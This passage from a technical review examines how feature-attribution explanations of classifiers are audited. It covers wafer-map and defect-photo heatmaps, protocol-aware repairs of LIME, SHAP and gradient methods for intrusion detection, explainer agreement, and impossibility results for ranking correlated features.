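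On a wafer map, zero means that there is no die, so a deletion test that sets pixels to zero makes holes in the wafer and produces layouts that may never occur in a factory. The layout also carries information. In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, Tolani (2026) trained the same network on several versions of 25,513 defect maps. One version changed every failed die to a healthy one, leaving only the layout. The network still reached a macro-F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.86 on full maps. A perfect score is 1, and Tolani puts random guessing at 0.125. For Edge-Ring, the layout alone gave 0.90.

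Some layouts may be prone to particular defects. If so, a model could use the layout as a shortcut, which could fail at another factory. Tolani's experiment shows that this shortcut exists in the dataset, but not that the audited models use it. A heatmap is unlikely to show whether they do, for much the same reason that heatmaps failed to reveal the planted blur.

The audit used only zeros and blur as fill values. A fill value of 1, which marks a healthy die, would remove the failure and leave the layout intact. It would also test whether the model would still predict "Scratch" if these dies had passed, which an engineer might want to know.

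The problem also occurs outside wafer inspection. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explainers on an ImageNet classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill value. They proved that this happens even for a linear model. Suppose f = 4a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 4 and setting b to zero lowers it by 10, so b is more important. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 2 on average for a and by 0.5 for b, which makes a more important. For linear models, RISE and integrated gradients are among the optimal explainers under zero fill, while the plain gradient is optimal under added noise.

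Picard and colleagues want a fill value to remove information without making the picture unlike the model's training data. Among the common fills they tested, those that removed information better also made the picture less like the training data. Using a generative model to paint in a realistic replacement does not solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow, and the classifier's output will not fall even though the heatmap correctly marked the snow. They propose instead a fill image computed separately for each model so that the model's last internal layer receives no signal. This gave a better compromise than the standard fills but did not eliminate the trade-off.

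The insertion test has a related weakness. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a blank one and gives higher scores to spread-out heatmaps such as those from RISE. The paper's own explainer does best on deletion. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings barely changed with the fill value, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data.

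Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a specific combination of model, explainer and fill value. The statement "rollout is faithful for ViT-Tiny" is incomplete without "when zeros replace the removed pixels". An audit certificate that leaves out the fill value is also incomplete, because changing that value can change the ranking.

### A second dataset: photographs of defective products

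The researchers repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of products and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors. The models only had to classify items as good or defective. All four were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and the researchers used one seed. The dataset includes outlines of the defects, so the researchers could compute IoU, the area where the highlighted region and the outlined defect overlap divided by their combined area.

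| Model | Own explainer: deletion area | RISE: deletion area | Own explainer: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Almost all the results changed. Rollout had the worst deletion area of the four models' own explainers, and RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that end in a grid of features. The researchers suggest that pretraining gave the models very different internal features. Using finer masks for RISE did not consistently help.

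Another possible cause is that a model trained to spot defects may classify a product with missing pieces as defective. This would fit DenseNet121's scores with RISE, a deletion area of 0.938 and an insertion area of 0.937. Each area is an average over the whole run, so the model must have remained confident even when most of the photograph was blank. If removal hardly changes the output, neither RISE nor the deletion test has much to measure. Testing the models on blank pictures would settle this.

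ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the outlined defects but had the worst deletion area among the models' own explainers, so plausibility and faithfulness again diverged. The IoU figures are rough, however, because the audit counted the highest-ranked half of all pixels as highlighted. If a defect covers 10% of the picture, even a perfect ranking cannot score above 0.2. The reported sample of 200 defective test photographs is also odd, because 15% of the 1,258 defective items would be about 189.

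### The audit workflow

Jia and colleagues turn their experience into a workflow with eight numbered steps. The right-hand column below applies it to DenseNet121 on wafer maps.

| Step | What the auditor does | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide what the explanation is for: auditing the model, locating defects, human review or further automation | Human review |
| 2–3 | Establish how well the model predicts before looking at explanations | Balanced accuracy of 0.90 |
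| 4 | Choose an explainer that suits the model: Grad-CAM if it ends in a spatial grid, rollout if it uses a class token | Grad-CAM |
| 5–6 | Score the heatmaps, then run the controls: random rankings, RISE and another fill value | 0.544, against 0.508 for random rankings and 0.130 for RISE; 0.681 with blur |
| 7 | If the explanation fails a control, find out why | Grad-CAM misses pixels that RISE finds |
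| 8 | Choose how to deploy the system, with stated limits | Keep the classifier and use RISE for offline audits |

The comparison in step 7 depends on the model. For a convolutional network with Grad-CAM, the auditor compares the heatmaps with random rankings and RISE, as in the table. For a vision transformer, the auditor compares full rollout with last-layer attention to see whether the problem comes from combining the layers or from the attention weights. On MVTec AD, last-layer attention scored 0.857, full rollout 0.770 and RISE 0.656. Combining the layers therefore helped, and the researchers suspect that the pretrained attention weights only partly match the new task. They recommend checking any pretrained model's usual explainer against RISE.

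The workflow sets no passing scores, and a model that fails a control is still deployed, with qualifications. Jia and colleagues consider DenseNet121 and ResNet18+CBAM suitable where accuracy matters most, provided that the faithfulness scores are reported with the accuracy figures. That is reasonable for the classifiers, but printing a deletion area beside a heatmap that is no better than chance is unlikely to protect the operator who sees it, and removing the heatmap would be safer.

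Their advice on displays for operators is harder to defend. They argue that consistency across similar wafers usually matters more for these displays, and they suggest studying ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny further because the two models' stability scores vary little. Swin-Tiny has the highest mean stability in the audit, but its heatmaps barely beat a random ranking and are almost uncorrelated with the failed dies.

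## An audit of attributions in network intrusion detection

Setting pixels to zero on a wafer map can create a layout that no factory would produce. The same fault is easier to identify in network traffic, because written rules determine which records can exist. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) audited explanations for systems that classify network connection records as normal traffic or attacks. Each record lists features such as the connection's duration, protocol and packet sizes. Some features apply to only one protocol. For example, TCP uses a SYN flag to open a connection, but UDP has no such flags, so a UDP record with a SYN flag is impossible.

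Explainers can easily generate such records. LIME alters features without checking whether the results fit together. SHAP fills in unrevealed features from other records, so it may combine one connection's TCP flags with another's UDP protocol. Integrated gradients starts from a reference of zeros and passes through records that are half TCP. A faithfulness test that replaces features with their averages has the same problem. Such records never occur in training or use, but the classifier's outputs on them still affect the explanation and its score. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this fault "domain blindness".

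### Two detectors that differ only on an impossible record

Suppose two detectors take the same two features: p, which is 1 for TCP and 0 for UDP, and s, which is 1 if there is a SYN flag and 0 otherwise. One computes f = s and the other computes g = p × s. They give the same output on all real traffic, because UDP has no SYN flag, but their explanations can differ. The table shows explanations for the TCP record with a SYN flag, using a SHAP background of (0, 0) and a fill value of 0.

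| | f = s | g = p × s |
|---|---|---|
| Output: TCP with a SYN flag | 1 | 1 |
| Output: TCP without a flag | 0 | 0 |
| Output: UDP without a flag | 0 | 0 |
| Output: UDP with a SYN flag (impossible) | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP attribution (p, s) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Deletion area, removing p first | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Deletion area, removing s first | 0.25 | 0.25 |

SHAP reveals s before p in half of its orders, so it queries the impossible record. The deletion test also creates that record if it removes p first. If it removes s first, it creates only possible records, and the two detectors get the same score.

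A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate to explain a model. Sarpong and Commey describe a published attack in which the model discriminates on real data but not on these records.

### The invariance theorem

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every query obeys the declared rules. Two models that return the same information on all records that obey the rules then receive the same explanation. They also receive the same test score if the test's queries also obey the rules.

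Suppose the explainer runs on both models with the same input and random seed. Its first query depends only on the input and the seed, so it is the same for both models. This query obeys the rules, so both models give the same answer. Each later query can depend only on the input, the seed and the earlier answers, so the queries and answers stay the same until the explainer stops. The explainer computes its result from these queries and answers, so the result is also the same. The same argument applies to test scores if we treat the explainer and the test as one longer procedure.

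When an explainer uses slopes, the condition requires more than equal outputs. For the TCP record with a flag, f and g both output 1, but the slope with respect to p is 0 for f and 1 for g. Even at a possible record, the slope depends on the model's outputs at impossible records nearby.

There is also a version for explainers that sometimes break the rules. Let Λ be the probability that a run makes at least one rule-breaking query. With matching random seeds,

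P(the explanations of f and g differ) ≤ the smaller of Λ(f) and Λ(g)

If 3% of runs on one of the models break a rule, the explanations can differ in at most 3% of runs. This probably gives no useful guarantee for standard LIME, because a single rule-breaking record among all those LIME generates makes the whole run count as breaking a rule. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not log the queries, so Λ is unknown for every explainer they tested.

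The theorem doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. An explainer that always outputs "c" makes no queries and satisfies it trivially. Obeying the rules can also change what an explanation describes. If SHAP corrects the impossible record by removing its SYN flag, both detectors get (0.5, 0.5), as the theorem requires. The protocol now gets half the credit for f's output, even though f doesn't use it. That is reasonable for an analyst who wants to know how the detector behaves on real traffic, where f and g are interchangeable. The original (0, 1) is more useful to a programmer who wants to know which inputs the detector uses.

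### Repairing four explainers

The audit's rules come in four kinds:

- **Allowed values:** durations and packet counts cannot be negative, and the protocol must be one of those on the list.
- **Order:** the largest packet size must be at least the average, and the average at least the smallest.
- **Protocol:** TCP-only flags must be zero for other protocols.
- **Arithmetic:** if a record includes the range of packet sizes, it must equal the largest minus the smallest.

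A repair routine enforces these rules in a fixed order. Given a UDP record with a SYN flag, a largest packet of 900 bytes, a smallest of 100 bytes and a stated range of 650, it would set the flag to zero and the range to 800.

The repaired LIME draws a protocol at random in proportion to the training data. It then draws every other discrete feature from training records with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous features, repairs the result and fits its linear formula as usual. The repaired SHAP takes its background from normal traffic. KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, also repairs every mixed record before querying the model. Two faster versions, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP, use the new background but don't repair records.

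For integrated gradients, the researchers replaced the all-zero reference with a training record close to the classifier's decision boundary. Continuous features still move in a straight line from the reference to the explained record. Discrete features then switch one group at a time, and each group's attribution is the resulting jump in output. This avoids half-TCP records and preserves additivity, but it can still break the protocol rule, for instance if the count of TCP flags rises while the protocol is still UDP.

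DeepLIFT, the fourth explainer, runs a neural network on both the input and a reference and passes the difference in output backwards through the layers. At each nonlinear unit it uses the multiplier

m = (unit's output − its output at the reference) / (unit's input − its input at the reference)

If a ReLU unit's input is 3 and its reference input is −1, its outputs are 3 and 0, so m = (3 − 0)/(3 − (−1)) = 3/4. The repaired version changes only the reference, choosing it by the same rule as integrated gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP are therefore the only methods for which the researchers control every generated record.

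### Six separate measures

El-Mahmoud and colleagues used four public datasets of network traffic: NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained a neural network, a random forest and an XGBoost model. They applied LIME and SHAP to all three models, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT only to the neural network.

Their audit profile has six entries, which they keep apart instead of averaging them into a trust score:

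- **Faithfulness:** the correlation between attributions and the fall in output when averages replace the top-ranked features.
- **Repeatability:** the overlap between the top features in repeated runs, computed as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list.
- **Stability under attack:** how similar the explanation stays after someone alters the record to fool the classifier and the repair routine then corrects it.
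- **Agreement:** the rank correlation between explanations from different combinations of model and explainer.
- **Usefulness:** how many features the developer can drop, guided by the explanations, and how much accuracy this costs.
- **Cost:** the time per explanation.

The table shows five of these for the neural network. The usefulness figures are medians over retrained classifiers, and the others are averages over the datasets. Each cell gives the value for the standard version, then the value for the repaired one.

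| | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.28 → −0.07 | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.54 |
| Repeatability | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Stability under attack | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.21 → 0.41 | −0.02 → 0.45 |
| Features dropped | 86.5% → 85.3% | 59.1% → 84.3% | 88.5% → 90.5% | 84.5% → 89.6% |
| Change in F1, points | −1.88 → −0.68 | −1.15 → −4.27 | −2.25 → −0.89 | −2.25 → −0.94 |
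| Milliseconds | 65 → 829 | 92 → 1,691 | 0.7 → 54.6 | 0.01 → 6.7 |

DeepLIFT improved or held steady on every measure except computational efficiency. LIME got worse on most measures, although it dropped many more features. On faithfulness, DeepLIFT overtook integrated gradients, while SHAP stayed first and LIME last.

In six settings, covering all three classifiers on UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, standard LIME returned the same top features every time. The repaired version's repeatability score averaged only 0.575 in those settings, ranging from 0.39 to 0.86. Two lists of five features would score 0.67 if they shared four features and 0.43 if they shared three.

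In the other six settings, on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017, repair raised LIME's average repeatability from 0.31 to 0.58, so it does not make LIME less repeatable in general. Repaired LIME was about equally repeatable in both groups of settings, while standard LIME scored perfectly in one and poorly in the other. Perfect scores are odd for LIME unless the researchers fixed its random seed, and the audit does not report its seeds.

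LIME's faithfulness changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the neural network. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the network's score fell from 0.49 to −0.30, so features with larger attributions tended to matter less. On NSL-KDD, it rose from −0.05 to 0.20. For the random forest, average faithfulness rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

These scores are hard to interpret because replacing values with averages can itself break the rules, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not extend to the published scores. Repaired LIME is fitted to possible records but scored on impossible ones, which may explain part of the fall. Repairing the test records too and rescoring both versions would show how much.

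### What the repair does not establish

The repaired LIME samples differently from the standard version and also corrects the records, so the correction alone may not explain all of the change in its attributions. Running the new sampling without the correction would separate the two effects. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, replacing the all-zero reference with a real record would change the attributions even if no rules had been broken. Nobody counted the rule violations, so it is also unclear how much the original explanations depended on impossible records.

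A record can obey all four kinds of rule and still be unrealistic. For example, a DNS lookup normally exchanges a few hundred bytes, but one that transferred a gigabyte would break none of the rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two stronger requirements that they did not test: that the record resembles real data, and that some actual sequence of packets could have produced it. Repaired LIME draws discrete features separately, so it may well combine values that never occur together. A model built to deceive explainers could therefore learn to recognise these unrealistic records instead of ones that break the rules.

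*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) makes testing on realistic inputs one of its three principles for judging attributions. A generative model can supply such inputs, but Sarpong and Commey note that someone must then verify the generative model. They also describe ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model, so that missing features are no longer new to the model being tested. ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it measures the accuracy of the new model rather than the one the auditor wants to deploy.

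### Agreement between explainers as evidence

Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes agreement between explainers as a kind of sanity check and proposes training models so that their explainers agree more often. But agreement is a much weaker check once a developer has trained the model to produce it.

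In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) make the philosophical case for relying on agreement between explainers. There is usually no correct explanation to compare with, but LIME, SHAP and heatmaps are prone to different errors, so if they all identify the same features, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. The explainers must also give different explanations for clearly different models or predictions, because otherwise they may agree regardless of the model or prediction. Each explainer must, by itself, give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Schuster and Boge accept that several methods can still agree and all be wrong, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how strongly agreement is related to correctness.

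The argument depends on independence, which *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) expresses in terms of probability. Suppose an explainer names a feature with probability 0.8 if the model relies on it and 0.2 if it does not. If the explainer names the feature, the probability that the model relies on it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second, independent explainer with the same error rates also names it, the probability rises to 0.94, because the odds multiply (4 × 4 = 16 to 1). If the second explainer always repeats the first one's answer, the probability stays at 0.8.

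Stegenga and Menon give an example from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers using several microscope techniques reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. The techniques relied on the same way of preparing samples, and most scientists later regarded the mesosome as an artefact. LIME and SHAP share a similar weakness, since both query the model with artificial records. A model that gives innocuous outputs on such records can lead both methods to the same false explanation.

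In the intrusion audit, the repaired versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed closely, with a rank correlation above 0.91 on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017 and 0.971 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both methods were applied to the same neural network, as they must be to test whether an explanation reflects that network. But they also used the same rule to select a reference record, so a poor reference would distort both.

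Their calculations are closely related too. The ReLU multiplier of 3/4 is the unit's average slope between −1 and 3. Integrated gradients averages slopes over the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages them unit by unit. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply signals together. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT's rule at each layer is equivalent to integrated gradients at that layer. A correlation of 0.971 between them is therefore only slightly better evidence than either explainer alone. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also say that the correlation is not an independent check of correctness.

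The pair of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also affects the audit's broader finding that average agreement was higher among repaired configurations (0.366) than among standard ones (0.217). On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the averages were 0.306 and 0.230. If half of the 12 configurations were repaired, they form 15 pairs, and leaving this one out lowers the repaired average on that dataset to about 0.26. The standard average may include a similar pair, because the standard versions of both methods start from zeros, but the audit does not give its correlation. The averages also mix different classifiers, which may rely on different features, so some explanations could disagree and still be correct.

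Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between explainers reveals something about the model only if the explainers share their reference and other assumptions, since otherwise they are measuring different things. On NSL-KDD, standard LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 for the same neural network, which could come from their different assumptions. Agreement, by contrast, is more informative when the explainers share fewer assumptions. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side so that experts can look for agreement. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so a match between them mostly confirms that KernelSHAP's approximation worked. A match with LIME is more informative because LIME shares fewer assumptions with the other two.

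The expected agreement between explainers also depends on the model. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to features that interact or depend on each other, and finds regions of the data where these effects are weak and explainers agree. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients agreed on f = 4a + 2b + 0c because these effects were weak there too. Agreement in such a region doesn't show how the explainers will perform elsewhere.

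Even well-founded agreement among explainers supports only the claim that the explanation reflects the model. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that explainers may agree strongly on a constant background noise. Their explanations would be accurate if the classifier used that noise as a shortcut.

An auditor could test whether the shared reference explains the 0.971 correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients by giving the two methods different reference records. If the correlation stayed high, the shared reference would not be the cause, although the methods' similar calculations still might be. Repaired KernelSHAP would be a better comparison, because it uses a different background and needs only the model's outputs.

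## Why rankings of correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and total at once

The intrusion audit compared several explainers on one trained network. The same explainer can also give a different explanation when the model changes. Suppose a bank predicts loan defaults from an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income). SHAP ranks income first. The bank then retrains the model with a different random seed. The new model is just as accurate, but SHAP now ranks the debt ratio first.

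Both rankings can be correct. Scale the two features so that each has an average of 0 and the same spread, and let the two models compute these risk scores:

f = −4 × income + 2 × debt ratio

g = −2 × income + 4 × debt ratio

If the debt ratio were exactly the negative of income, both formulas would reduce to −6 × income. With a strong but imperfect correlation, they would still predict almost equally well. Such models are *near-equivalent*, and a collection of them is called a Rashomon set. Averaged over many applicants, the sizes of SHAP's attributions are in the ratio 4 to 2 for f and 2 to 4 for g.

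Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no way of ranking the features avoids this conflict.

### The proof

A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it never places one feature above another when the model's attributions put them in the opposite order. It is *stable* if it stays the same for all the near-equivalent models. It is *total* if it places every feature above or below every other. Caraker and colleagues call a total ranking "complete", a word the attribution literature already uses for additivity. The two properties are unrelated. For example, attributions of 3 and 3 may add up to the right total but leave the features tied.

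The theorem assumes only that two near-equivalent models, such as f and g, have opposite orders for some pair of features. Suppose a ranking is faithful to both models, stable and total.

1. Because the ranking is total, it places income either above or below the debt ratio.
2. If it places income above, stability means that the same order applies to g. But g gives the debt ratio the larger attribution, so the ranking is unfaithful to g.
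3. If it places income below, the same order applies to f, which gives income the larger attribution. The ranking is then unfaithful to f.

Either way there is a contradiction, so no such ranking exists. The argument applies to any method that gives each feature a number, not only SHAP.

Caraker and colleagues use a stricter definition of faithfulness, which requires the ranking to reproduce every difference in the model's attributions. A tie between income and the debt ratio is therefore unfaithful to both f and g, and faithfulness and stability contradict each other even without totality. The three-way conflict arises only if a tie counts as faithful because it asserts nothing false. That convention is reasonable, but a tie still omits the difference between the two features' attributions in f.

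If income and the debt ratio play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping their roles in any model that relies more on income gives a model that relies more on the debt ratio and has the same expected error. The two models therefore rank the features in opposite orders. Boosted-tree programs such as XGBoost can produce either model. If the first tree splits on income, it removes much of the signal that the debt ratio shares with income, so later trees rely less on the debt ratio. With another random sample of the data, the first tree may split on the debt ratio instead.

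A ranking of correlated features can still be faithful, stable and total if one feature is clearly more useful than the other. A conflict between these properties also requires some randomness in training or a change in the data. XGBoost returns the same model for every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random.

The researchers also checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can verify. Their formalisation has 305 theorems and lemmas and covers the impossibility, the main results on averaging and several extensions. It uses 16 axioms, some of them about how boosted trees divide their splits among correlated features. The impossibility theorem uses none of these and assumes only that opposite orders exist. Writing the formalisation exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. The formalisation does not cover the experiments or surveys, and a Lean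 proof cannot establish that a particular bank's models have opposite orders.

### Explaining one model or averaging many

If the bank explains only the single model it has trained, the ranking is faithful and total but may flip when the bank retrains. The bank can instead average over many models and report ties, which makes the ranking stable but no longer total.

Caraker and colleagues call their averaging method DASH. The bank trains M models with different seeds, and the usual recommendation is M = 25. For each model, it computes every feature's average absolute SHAP value over a set of cases, then averages these values across the models. The deployed model and its predictions do not change.

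Averaging f and g gives 3 for both features, an exact tie. This is unusual, because the averages of 25 real models will almost never be equal to the last decimal. If two features really are interchangeable, the order of their averages remains a coin flip however many models the bank trains. The stability therefore comes from a rule for declaring ties, and the researchers use a statistical test for this. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two features' importance in model i, and let s be the standard deviation of these differences:

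Z = |average of dᵢ| / (s / √M)

A pair of features counts as unstable if Z, the mean difference in their importance scores divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. Suppose income's score minus debt ratio's score is 0.10, 0.06, −0.04, 0.08 and −0.02 in five models. The mean difference is 0.036, the standard deviation is 0.062 and Z is 1.29, so the bank reports a tie.

The test is less suitable than a direct count of reversals for predicting how often retraining will reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues state that pairs above 1.96 flip in at most about 2.5% of models. But their own formula for the flip rate, Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and M is the number of models, gives 19% for five models and 35% for 25 at Z = 1.96. The figures differ because Z measures how sure the auditor can be about the average, and that certainty grows with every added model even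 if their rankings still differ. If 25 models had the same average and spread as the five above, Z would be 2.89 and the pair would pass, although about 28% of models would still rank the debt ratio first.

Averaging feature importance over retrained models can also require many models before the ranking is stable. In a breast-cancer dataset, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. With averages of 25 models, the flip rate was still 29.8%. With averages of 50 it was zero, but the study had only 50 models, so every such average probably contained the same ones. The study's formula for the number of models needed gives about 120 for this pair, even if a 5% flip rate is acceptable.

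### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and looked at all pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate was the share of models that ranked its two features in the less common order. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%. This was true of 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

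The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But a dataset can also count as unstable by chance. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. In a dataset with 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one appears unstable is about 79% if the pairs are independent. This may explain part of the difference between small and large datasets. A dataset also counts as unstable if the only pair that flips consists of two features that hardly matter to the model.

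Their credit examples are more mixed than the coin flip they describe in their introduction. In simulated data where income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped in only 8% of cases. In data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, one of them at 0.86, but none was unstable and every Z was above 36. Explanations of individual decisions changed much more in another simulation, which had five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top-ranked reason depended on which of 25 models the researchers queried. A bank can't tell from the correlations alone whether its explanations are stable, so it has to retrain the model a few times and check whether they change.

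### Which explanation suits the deployed model

If the bank is going to deploy f, an audit of claim 1 (that the explanation reflects the model) should use f's own attributions. For an applicant whose income and debt ratio are both one unit above average, the risk score is −4 + 2 = −2 under f and −2 + 4 = +2 under g. Such applicants are rare because the two features usually move in opposite directions. If the bank refuses applicants with scores above zero, it would accept this person under f and refuse them under g. Averaging the importances from the two models gives 3 for each feature, which describes neither decision.

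Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has one reproducible ranking. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. They are less careful about fairness audits, arguing that using SHAP to check for reliance on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, is a coin flip when the postcode is correlated with an equally useful feature. That may be true if each audit retrains the model. But once the bank has chosen a model, whether it relies on the postcode is fixed, and applicants are affected regardless of what another seed would have produced. Averaging the deployed model's SHAP values with those of models that nobody will use could hide its heavy reliance on the postcode.

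The average is more useful for claims about the data or the training procedure, such as "income is a better predictor of default than the debt ratio". The bank can also use it to see that its stated reasons may change when it next retrains the model. If the bank wants one explanation for both purposes, it can deploy the average of the models' outputs. The signed SHAP values of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values, so the averaged explanation would then describe the system in use.

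### Different behaviour with the same attribution

Even correctly computed attributions for the deployed model may not show how it responds to a change in a feature. The main result on this is by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers attribution methods that are additive and linear. *Linear* here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as proving that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a misreading.)

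The theorem concerns one feature of an input and a range around that feature's value. It assumes that some of the attribution method's reference data lie outside the range, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units usually meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, for any such behaviour and any number φ, some model behaves that way inside the range and gives the feature an attribution of φ.

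The table gives outputs for two example models, each with a single feature. Between the listed values, the outputs follow straight lines. The reference is 0 and the input is 10.

| Feature value | 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Output of model B | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With one feature, additivity fixes the attribution at 5 − 1 = 4 for both models. But near the input, raising the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. Changing A's output at the reference from 1 to 9 would make its attribution −4 without altering its behaviour for feature values between 9 and 11. A positive attribution therefore does not show that raising the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature.

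Therefore, no test that uses only the attribution can reliably distinguish the two behaviours. For the worst-case model of each kind, the test's rates of correct answers add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem still allows attributions to be reliable in some cases. They recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and an auditor who knows enough about the model to rule out most alternatives may also be able to rely on them.

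Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, their smoothed version and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

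An audit based only on SHAP values cannot certify that a higher income lowers the risk score, or that the model ignores postcodes, unless it also restricts what the model could be. Measuring the stability or sparsity of the SHAP values does not help, because these checks use the same numbers. A deletion test does query the model, but it shows only how the model responds to the replacements the tester chose.

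### What direct queries can settle

An auditor who can run the model can change the feature and observe the output. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by at least 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. If the output does change by at least 0.01 somewhere, it must also differ from its starting value over a stretch of feature values at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range. A randomly chosen query therefore has at least a 20% chance of detecting a difference, and the probability that eleven such queries all miss it is at most 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. If the model ignores the feature, the output never changes, so there are no false alarms.

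The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time, again with no false alarms. The guarantee also depends on a known limit on how fast the output can change. Without one, the queries could miss a narrow spike.

The auditor still has to decide which change to test. If income rises and the debt ratio stays fixed, the applicant's monthly debt payments must have risen too. To find out what a pay rise would do, the auditor should hold the payments constant and let the debt ratio fall.

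### A reliability score for individual cases

Banks often train several candidate models before choosing one, and can use the others to check how much an explanation depends on that choice. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared every pair of SHAP rankings on cases where all five models gave the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. This disagreement need not come from correlated features, because trees can represent interactions between features and a plain logistic regression cannot.

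The reliability score R for a case x is the average rank correlation over all pairs of k models:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ correlation(E(x; Mᵢ), E(x; Mⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

R is the average correlation between the attributions of each pair of models. For three models with pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, R is 0.6. To validate the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with R above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases with R below 0.5. He suggests reporting an explanation when R is above 0.7 and flagging it as uncertain when R is below 0.5.

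The gap between 89.2% and 34.1% is large, but he chose the thresholds on the same datasets he used to test them, and he calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees. A low R means that another model with the same prediction would probably have given different reasons, not that the deployed model's explanation is unfaithful. A high R doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either, since the explainer that always answers "c" would get a perfect R of 1.

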